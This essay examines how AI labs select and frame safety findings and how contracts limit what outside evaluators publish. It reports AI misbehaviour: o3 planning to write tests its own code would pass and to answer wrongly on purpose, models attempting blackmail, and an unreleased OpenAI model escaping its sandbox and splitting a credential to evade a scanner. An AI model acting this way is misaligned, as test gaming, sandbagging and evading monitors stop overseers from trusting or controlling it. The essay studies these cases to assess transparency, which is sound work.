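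Gao's view of outsiders has some support. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a paper in which researchers compared work on "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to studies of ape language about 50 years ago. They warned that a small, close-knit community could read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

The article also quotes a former OpenAI employee describing an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. These are anonymous recollections from one company, but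 they are more direct evidence of unequal treatment of good and bad news than a list of incentives, which can't show that it happened.

### Uneven silence and favourable silence

Readers can tell these explanations apart only if they know what pattern of omissions each would produce. Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, shows how much an organisation can fail to see without anyone hiding it. After studying NASA's records, Vaughan concluded that its managers had followed the safety rules and that the disaster was a mistake. The accepted story had been that they knowingly broke the rules under pressure to keep to the launch schedule.

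For years, engineers had found damage to the shuttle's booster rockets after some flights. Each time they identified a local cause, fixed it and judged the risk acceptable, so they came to accept more and more damage. The officials who reviewed their work could not easily spot the trend, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and the officials relied on briefings from the teams responsible for those parts. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the ordinary structure of an organisation keeps people from knowing what goes on elsewhere in it. Specialists use language others do not follow, and executive summaries leave things out.

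A system card written by many teams could easily have the same problem. The person who writes the summary may not realise that a result deep in the cyber security chapter undermines a claim about alignment. Structural secrecy of this kind would leave some topics covered well and others badly, but the gaps would not tend to make the lab look better.

*Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that some organisations depend for their survival on following the practices society expects of them, even if these do little for the actual work. They protect themselves by decoupling, which means separating their official structure from what they do every day. Hospitals try to ignore figures on how many patients they cure, schools play down measures of achievement, and inspections become ceremonial. A decoupled lab would talk about its new safety policies and committees,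 and say less about whether they work. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) also draws on this theory to interpret how labs report changes to their safety frameworks.

Suppose a lab has 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable findings and leaves half of them out of its summary. If it omits 10 of each, readers get an incomplete but balanced picture. If it omits 5 favourable and 15 unfavourable findings, readers see three favourable findings for every unfavourable one. If the lab chose its omissions at random, a split at least that lopsided against the unfavourable findings would happen only about once in 500 times. It would be less surprising if whole chapters dropped out together, as they might under structural secrecy.

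Even a clear bias towards good news would not prove that anyone intended it. Meyer and Rowan think that decoupled organisations rely largely on good faith, with both insiders and outsiders overlooking awkward facts. Vaughan found that cost and schedule pressures at NASA affected engineers' judgement before they consciously weighed their options. Structural secrecy does not by itself favour good news, but commercial pressures in the same organisation can cause it to.

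The private beliefs of people at the lab would be more revealing. Leaders expect more danger than they publicly admit if the strategic version is right, whereas Gao's view implies that many employees are too optimistic in private too, and that their published claims may match their beliefs quite closely. An evaluator with access to staff could ask them for written forecasts before a release, then compare the forecasts with the system card and with what happened later.

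### Safetywashing and intent

Critics often call flattering safety claims "safetywashing", after "greenwashing". The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" after noticing that hotels asked guests to reuse towels to help the planet, when the real aim was often to increase profits. An AI company might similarly publicise a safety team that has little power, or choose whichever definition of "safety" is easiest to meet.

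The word "safetywashing" has since taken on other meanings. Some researchers use it for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. They found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rise with their general capabilities and training compute, so a developer could advertise a model as safer when it is only more capable. Transformer uses the word for companies' practice of warning of catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the ones who can build the technology responsibly.

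People disagree about whether safetywashing has to be deliberate. In an argument about a research programme at Anthropic, a defender of its researchers said that the accusation was a personal attack on people who sincerely cared about safety. The defender argued that the researchers might just be wrong, and that anyone alleging bad motives needed extra evidence because error was the simpler explanation. The other side answered that hardly anyone schemes consciously, but that people whose employer has billions of dollars at stake convince themselves that profitable work is also good work. They said outsiders should be free to consider that possibility without first proving dishonesty.

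Whether labs bend the evidence by design or because of incentives matters for assigning blame, but not for judging whether a system card is misleading. A claim can therefore reasonably be called safetywashing if it makes a product or company look safer than the evidence shows, whatever the motive. Outsiders can test an accusation of greenwashing by measuring a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows for certain which approach to AI safety is correct, so critics can easily accuse any research they disagree with of safetywashing. Critics who use the term should be able to identify the claim and the evidence it goes beyond.

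### The charge that labs exaggerate danger

Other critics think labs mislead the public in the opposite direction. In *Dear AI Companies* (2026), Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, accuses them of "doom trolling". He was reacting to a report in which Anthropic discussed AI that designs its own successors and the risk of humans losing control of it. He compares this to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed.

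Newport argues that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their warnings. If they do, they should stop building the technology and try to make everyone else stop. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. This leaves out a view many lab employees hold, that the danger is real but would be greater if they quit and left the field to less careful companies. That belief may be wrong or self-serving, but someone who holds it can sincerely warn people and keep working.

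The suggested motives for alarming talk vary. In Amanpour and Company's interview *Doom Trolling* (2026), Newport said that it makes a company seem important and helps it recruit engineers who share such fears. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) excerpts an essay in which Newport quotes the venture capitalist David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hold back smaller rivals. But Newport thinks the main cause is that people in Silicon Valley are used to talking this way. This explanation is structural, much like Gao's, but the distortion is towards alarm instead of reassurance.

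One reader of Newport's essay pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew about the risks of their products and worked hard to conceal them. Exaggerating the danger of your own product is an unusual way to sell it. Another reader replied that the labs might be exaggerating risks for the same reason the fossil fuel companies hid them, to attract investors.

Newport's factual claims are easier to check than his claims about motives. He told Amanpour and Company that Claude Mythos was no revolutionary jump over earlier models in finding or exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had at first released the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical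 gain in finding them. Anthropic's warning was therefore better supported than Newport allowed. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, which also makes it harder to dismiss the company's report on self-improving AI as theatre.

Newport also noticed that AI executives played down their predictions of mass job losses at about the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about going public. The executives then talked more about superintelligence. The timing is suspicious, but they could also have changed their minds for good reasons.

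Both charges could be true, since a lab might exaggerate how powerful AI will become, which impresses investors, while understating the risks of the model it is selling today. Gao's observation that lab employees tend to underestimate progress is evidence against the charge of exaggeration, at least as a description of what ordinary staff believe. Critics on both sides should also decide in advance what would change their minds, because if they treat every warning as marketing and every reassurance as a cover-up, nothing a lab publishes could count in its favour.

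## The labs' defence

A lab accused of selective framing can reply that it has good reasons for most of its omissions. It can also point to the bad news it has published, some of which nobody else could have revealed. The strength of this second defence depends on how much each disclosure hurt the lab.

### Reasons to withhold, select and review

Some safety results would help attackers. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and train further. To estimate the worst a well-funded attacker could do with it, OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the results and outlines the method, but the researchers did not release the altered model.

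Labs also have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic (2025) said it had cut passages from its pilot report on sabotage risk because they would make misuse easier or reveal commercially sensitive information. Outsiders can rarely check whether a particular cut was necessary, and some doubt that it was. OpenAI said it had filtered dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, but gave few details. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's post *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results* thought a company could share far more about its filtering without giving away trade secrets.

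Even a lab with nothing to hide has to choose what to report. In one set of tests for scheming, OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 scenarios, or 1,300 runs per model. Almost nobody would read them all. An average summarises the runs, but a few extreme scenarios can dominate it, so OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed.

Labs defend their review of outside work on similar grounds. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements so that the company can show them confidential material, such as unreleased models. OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all of them and says payment never depends on the results.

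Tests do go wrong in ways that someone who knows the model might notice. When OpenAI tried to trick Anthropic's Claude models into giving harmful answers, its automatic grader marked some tactful refusals as failures. After reading many answers, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the small gap between Claude and OpenAI's own best models. But a lab could correct mistakes like this without the power to approve the final text.

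Finally, labs began much of this disclosure voluntarily. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company might have later. Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required such a report, but it published one anyway, with reviews by an internal team and by METR. It seems unfair to judge a lab more harshly for a voluntary report than a rival for publishing nothing, but a misleading report does readers the same harm whether or not it was required.

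### Anthropic's study of learning with AI

Anthropic sells AI that writes code, and in January 2026 it published evidence that programmers learn less when AI helps them. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. They gave everyone up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

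According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. Shen and Tamkin had registered their plan and grading rubric in advance. They also described four pilot studies, including two in which at least a quarter of the people meant to work without AI used it anyway. Readers could therefore see how many attempts preceded the main result.

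How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups were tiny, and the study could not show that the habits caused the scores.

The blogger jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, objected that the group without AI also lacked ordinary aids such as code completion, so the study compared having tools with having none. The criticism is fair, although the group with the worse tools scored higher. Later papers report similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes repeated experiments in which AI improved people's immediate performance but left their later unaided ability flat or reduced. The results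 depended heavily on how people used AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed.

The result was unwelcome for Anthropic but did it little harm. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the study had no bearing on whether Claude was safe to release. Anthropic's summary recommended "learning modes", including its own, and explained why the result need not contradict its earlier finding that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%. But the company did not understate the main result. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, while Anthropic announced 17, which made AI look slightly worse.

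### Two rivals test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy without web access. OpenAI's o3 answered far more questions correctly but also made more things up. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

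The scheming tests showed almost no difference between the two companies' models. One test set an impossible programming task to see whether a model would falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI published an extract in which o3 recognised that the task was impossible and planned to write tests that its own code would pass. In another extract, o3 planned to get questions wrong on purpose because it had been led to believe that it would lose some of its abilities if it scored highly.

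In its half of the exercise, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often looked somewhat more worrying than either Claude model, VentureBeat reported. Those three models gave detailed help with making drugs and bioweapons and with planning terrorist attacks. The Claude models were better at subtle sabotage. Every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operators, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan Terror Attacks and Attempted Blackmail*.

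When a rival runs the tests, the lab that made the model neither picks them nor writes up the results, which removes one source of selection. Both labs also published findings favourable to their competitor. But the exercise covered only models that were already public, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 a few weeks before the results came out.

OpenAI also chose its words carefully. Its list of lessons from Anthropic's tests began with the strength of its own reasoning models. It related the findings on misuse to its work on "disallowed content, such as hate speech or illicit advice", a mild description of bioweapons and terrorism. It did link to Anthropic's report and recommend reading it alongside its own.

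### OpenAI's account of a model that left its sandbox

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an unreleased model that the company's staff were using. OpenAI had trained it to work alone for very long periods, and it had recently disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. In one experiment, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to GitHub.

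In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it for using an access credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI paused use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

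This disclosure was probably more damaging to OpenAI than the other two, because the company admitted that its existing tests had missed serious problems. Outsiders had already seen the GitHub post, and six later record-setting entries in the benchmark cited it, but they might never have learned about the credential if OpenAI had not disclosed how the model had managed to post it. However, the company did not say how often the model misbehaved or what share of the bad behaviour the new monitor caught, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards removed half of the danger or nearly all of it.

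Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for its candour and for pausing the model, but argued that the model was still badly misaligned and that the company was mostly getting better at catching the misalignment. He reported that OpenAI had not shared the write-up from its official social media account because it worried about appearing to engage in self-promotional hype.

### What OpenAI did with outside advice on gpt-oss

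OpenAI's handling of the gpt-oss review is some of the best evidence for the defence, because outsiders can compare two accounts of it. The company asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method for estimating what an attacker could do with the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent, and explained why it declined the other three:

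| Urgent recommendation declined | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model generate several attempts and use the best | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, to decide whether a model is high-risk | The test was imperfect, but dropping it would leave a major gap |
| Measure how far gpt-oss could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give | Closed models refused few of the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would show little |

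The decision to keep ProtocolQA mattered because dropping it could have made it easier for a model to count as high-risk. METR (2025) pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. OpenAI also added a similar test based on unpublished procedures, and o3 fell short of the experts on that too.

METR had made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of these, but METR counted eight. They disagreed about a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as high-risk. OpenAI listed this as done. METR considered it only partly addressed, because OpenAI had said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but would not reveal the thresholds or how it had registered them. METR's discussion of this point originally mentioned differences between a draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version.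 OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the reference. METR complied, told readers what it had removed, and said its conclusions had not changed.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. OpenAI told METR why it declined the less urgent suggestions, but the model card gives reasons only for the three urgent ones it declined. Greenblatt thought OpenAI had chosen its reviewers fairly, but he could not tell whether they agreed with OpenAI's overall conclusion. He was not convinced that the tests ruled out a high-risk classification, and thought there was about a 25% chance that the model would, in retrospect, deserve one.

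### Whether bad news can prove candour

Critics can accept all of this and reply that a lab may publish some bad news while hiding worse, and that this makes people trust the rest of what it publishes. The learning study earned Anthropic some trust. jenniferplusplus would have dismissed the result as bait if it had come from anyone else, and the blogger smbadiwe credited the company with "institutional integrity" for publishing it. Critics can also point out that the study, the joint tests and the sandbox account did not threaten any planned release. The study used another company's model, OpenAI had just launched a successor to the models that Anthropic tested, and it described its runaway model only after adding new safeguards.

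A lab can answer that this makes candour impossible to prove, since critics will treat anything it discloses as self-promotion and accuse it of concealment if it says nothing. OpenAI's worry about looking self-promotional suggests that companies already feel this problem. Some disclosures are also hard to dismiss as risk-free for the lab. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk for Mythos 5.1 in the system card it published with the model, when the news could still have put customers off.

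To settle the matter, someone would need to see what a lab left out. Counting favourable and unfavourable omissions would not be enough, because the worst results are often also the most dangerous to publish. If a model could help someone make a weapon, an honest lab would withhold the details and might look biased for doing so. An outside reviewer with full access should therefore first set aside omitted material that would help attackers or competitors if published. This exception should usually cover methods but not conclusions, since Wallace and colleagues published their conclusions without releasing the altered model.

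Suppose that 60 results remain that would be harmless to publish, of which 30 are favourable, 20 are mildly unfavourable and 10 are bad enough to delay a release. A lab that cuts only for length might publish half of each group, including 15 unfavourable results. A lab that uses minor bad news to gain trust might publish 20 favourable results, 14 mildly unfavourable ones and none of the worst. Anyone who counted only the unfavourable results published would find the two labs almost equally candid. But a lab that gave each result an even chance of publication would omit all ten of the worst only about once in a thousand times, and a good summary should be even less likely to omit them, because it should favour serious results over minor ones. The reviewer would need a list of the tests drawn up before the results came in, because otherwise the lab could leave out tests with awkward results.

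## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators who see what a lab left out can help the public only if they are free to report it. Anyone can test a public model, usually without needing permission to publish the results. Labs share unreleased models, training records and internal documents only under contract, and the contract specifies who makes the final decision about what the evaluator publishes. Deeper access tends to bring more restrictions because more of what the evaluator learns is secret.

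### OpenAI's contract terms in 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. It called the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. Evaluators could use their own results in research and academic publications if the use was not commercial, they disclosed no confidential information, and OpenAI approved the text in writing beforehand.

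OpenAI defined confidential information to include the terms of the agreement, almost anything the evaluator learned about the company while doing the work, and the evaluator's own "work product". If an evaluator measured how often an unreleased model lied, for example, that figure was confidential.

Under the rule on unreleased models, results stopped counting as output from a non-public model once OpenAI released the model, but the definition of a non-public model also covered individual versions. If an evaluator tested an early version in June and OpenAI released an improved one in July, the June results would apparently still be confidential, even if they exposed a problem that OpenAI had only partly fixed.

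In one excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets, and did not apply to non-commercial research on the public version of a model. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Mythos between April and November 2026, so a finding that an evaluator must withhold for two years will usually describe a model that few people still use by the time it is published.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause is not limited to those grounds. It lists no acceptable reasons for refusing and sets no deadline for an answer. OpenAI may never have refused for a bad reason, but if it had, the clause alone would have given an evaluator little protection.

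OpenAI let evaluators tell readers that it had to approve their work, although the terms were confidential and, read strictly, would have prohibited this. METR opened its review of the gpt-oss tests with a note that its non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval, and disclosed the one material cut that OpenAI had requested. METR added that its earlier report on GPT-5 had gone through a similar process, and that it had not changed its conclusions in either case after OpenAI's review.

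That assurance covers only what happened after OpenAI read the drafts. An evaluator who knows that a company must approve a report may word it more gently from the start. Comparing the draft with the published text would not reveal this, because the gentler wording would be in both.

### Control over the facts

METR later negotiated better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

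METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft one week before the planned publication date. METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies could therefore decide which facts about themselves were published, but METR decided what to conclude. This is much better for readers than a veto over the whole text, but a conclusion is less persuasive when the evaluator can't show all the evidence for it. METR said that companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. It mentioned a removal in the report only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about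 risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement.

The companies could also leave the pilot without an announcement at any point before they approved the release of their information. METR calls this a silent exit. A company could have joined, read an alarming private report about itself and withdrawn without readers knowing that it had taken part.

Silent exits can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious safety problem, and half of each group join an assessment. Five of the ten participants with a serious problem then leave after seeing the evaluator's findings. The public report covers the remaining 45 companies, of which five, or 11%, have a serious problem, compared with 20% in the whole industry. Readers would have good reason to suspect the five that left if their exits were public, but they can't distinguish them from the 50 that never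 joined. Only 15 of these 55 absent companies, or 27%, have a serious problem, so absence alone is weak evidence of one.

Making exits public might have discouraged companies from joining, and METR was asking for more access and editorial freedom than it had received before. One compromise would be to publish how many companies started without naming those that left, but there are so few frontier labs that outsiders could probably guess which ones had left.

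METR was unusually frank about its own restraint. It said that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies had influenced both the offer of a silent exit and how hard it argued against redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

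Leaving out weak or marginal claims is normal editing, but it biases a report if equally weak claims favorable to the company stay in. METR did not say whether it held favorable and unfavorable claims to the same standard. It stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to evaluators and to the public. One reader of METR's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

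### Four tests for a redaction

Evaluators can also check what a lab removes from its own documents. Anthropic gave METR the uncut version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work or systems. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the evaluator judged the cuts by four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
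- Balance: whether the cuts were a reasonable compromise between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any of the missing passages mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic made five cuts, labelling four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR mostly accepted the labels, but said that one of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. It also thought the public safety label should have mentioned Anthropic's own operational security. These corrections are useful because many readers will accept a cut that protects the public more readily than one that protects the company.

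METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The cuts did not greatly affect METR's conclusions. Readers can't see the passages, but they know how many there are, why Anthropic removed them, and what METR, which has read them, thinks of those reasons.

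The criteria did not cover Anthropic's private answers to METR on more than two dozen questions, and METR did not assess whether those answers should have been in the report. Some of them led METR to soften or drop a criticism. The published review is therefore milder than it would have been on the public evidence alone, and readers have to trust METR's judgment that the answers justified this. In at least one answer, however, Anthropic admitted to methodological problems in an experiment, and METR told readers that this slightly increased its expectation of undetected problems elsewhere.

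An evaluator who checks only the redactions won't find facts the lab left out of its report. METR could also have applied its materiality test to the private answers and listed the topics of any that had changed its mind.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their companies. A few months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that outsiders need the same access as employees to assess those risks.

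Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, under an arrangement announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison describes the staff's access better than their authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it.

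On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four evaluators, each with its own subject: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is studying whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce sets out its terms in some detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo does so in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

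| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Planned publications | Two reports | One report |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits | Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
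| Describing its own limits | Apollo may explain its working conditions and how redactions affected its conclusions | Transluce may say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the limits of that run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of how OpenAI monitors its models.

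Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work can make models safer, but a lab has less reason to fear what a contractor will tell the public, so Goodfire's involvement is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats independent criticism.

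Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company, then to executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report.

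The committee may therefore learn things the public does not, and could act on them. But it is part of OpenAI's governance, so an evaluator that loses an argument over publication cannot appeal to anyone outside the organisation.

The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, at least one of which it will work with. This restriction resembles OpenAI's 2025 contract terms and may be the most important in the agreement. Apollo had warned that some of the most severe risks could arise when companies use models internally, long before release. If OpenAI decided never to release a model, Transluce could tell the committee about the model's problems but could not publish its results.

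The four agreements give evaluators more freedom to describe their limits than the 2025 excerpts did. Transluce will report what additional access it asked for, whether OpenAI agreed, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Readers will then be able to tell a refused request from a question Transluce overlooked, although they still won't know what Transluce would have found with that access.

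OpenAI can also ask the four evaluators to delay publication. In September it had already listed time to fix findings before publication among its principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense when a finding would help an attacker, and security researchers commonly give software companies time to fix a flaw before they describe it. It makes less sense for a finding about a model's honesty, which customers may want to know before they rely on the model. A delay also lets the lab announce a problem and its fix together. If an evaluator finds a problem in March and publishes in June, few readers of such an announcement will think about the people who used the model in between.

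### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself said that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

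Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and approved of the choice of evaluators, but he concluded that OpenAI had not kept the promise Altman made in September. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a claim he found plausible. But it did not mention Altman's promise, and he took this as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was providing deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Deep access can still fall short of what an employee has. An evaluator can see very sensitive records of one training run and still know less about the company than a new employee who can read Slack and ask colleagues questions.

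By early December, Apollo was publicly complaining that its access was too limited for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI was limiting the pilot to "one part of one model's training", although Apollo's November announcement had described work across training, testing and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result.

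Apollo's complaint reflects badly on the scope OpenAI allowed, but somewhat well on the company's publication terms. Under the 2025 terms, an evaluator could have breached its contract by revealing how narrow it was. Apollo could object within weeks of the announcement because it had secured the right to explain the conditions it worked under. If Apollo later reports finding no sign of models working against OpenAI, readers will know how little of the company it could examine.

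### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator which questions to ask. Von Arx told NPR they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI draws up a list of employees Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

The rule on confirming what employees say has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may misremember an event or know only part of it. But it also gives OpenAI some control over undocumented evidence. If an employee tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, and no document records this, Apollo cannot publish the claim unless OpenAI confirms it. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot tell them what the employee said.

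Employees also have to consider their own jobs. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

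A week later, in an open letter, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to act in ways that "until last week, were an integral part of working at OpenAI". They also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They addressed the letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee that will hear Transluce's complaints.

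OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. It said that it had investigated, that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared, if anything, and whether the company's rules allowed it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, and it could hardly give evaluators deep access if employees felt free to share whatever they liked. But the dismissals, even if justified, could make other employees more cautious, particularly if the line between normal cooperation and a leak is unclear.

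A modest increase in employees' caution can greatly reduce an evaluator's chance of learning about a problem. Suppose ten employees know about a problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. If no employee mentions the problem, the evaluator could truthfully write that nobody had reported it, even though OpenAI had redacted nothing.

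### The wish to be invited back

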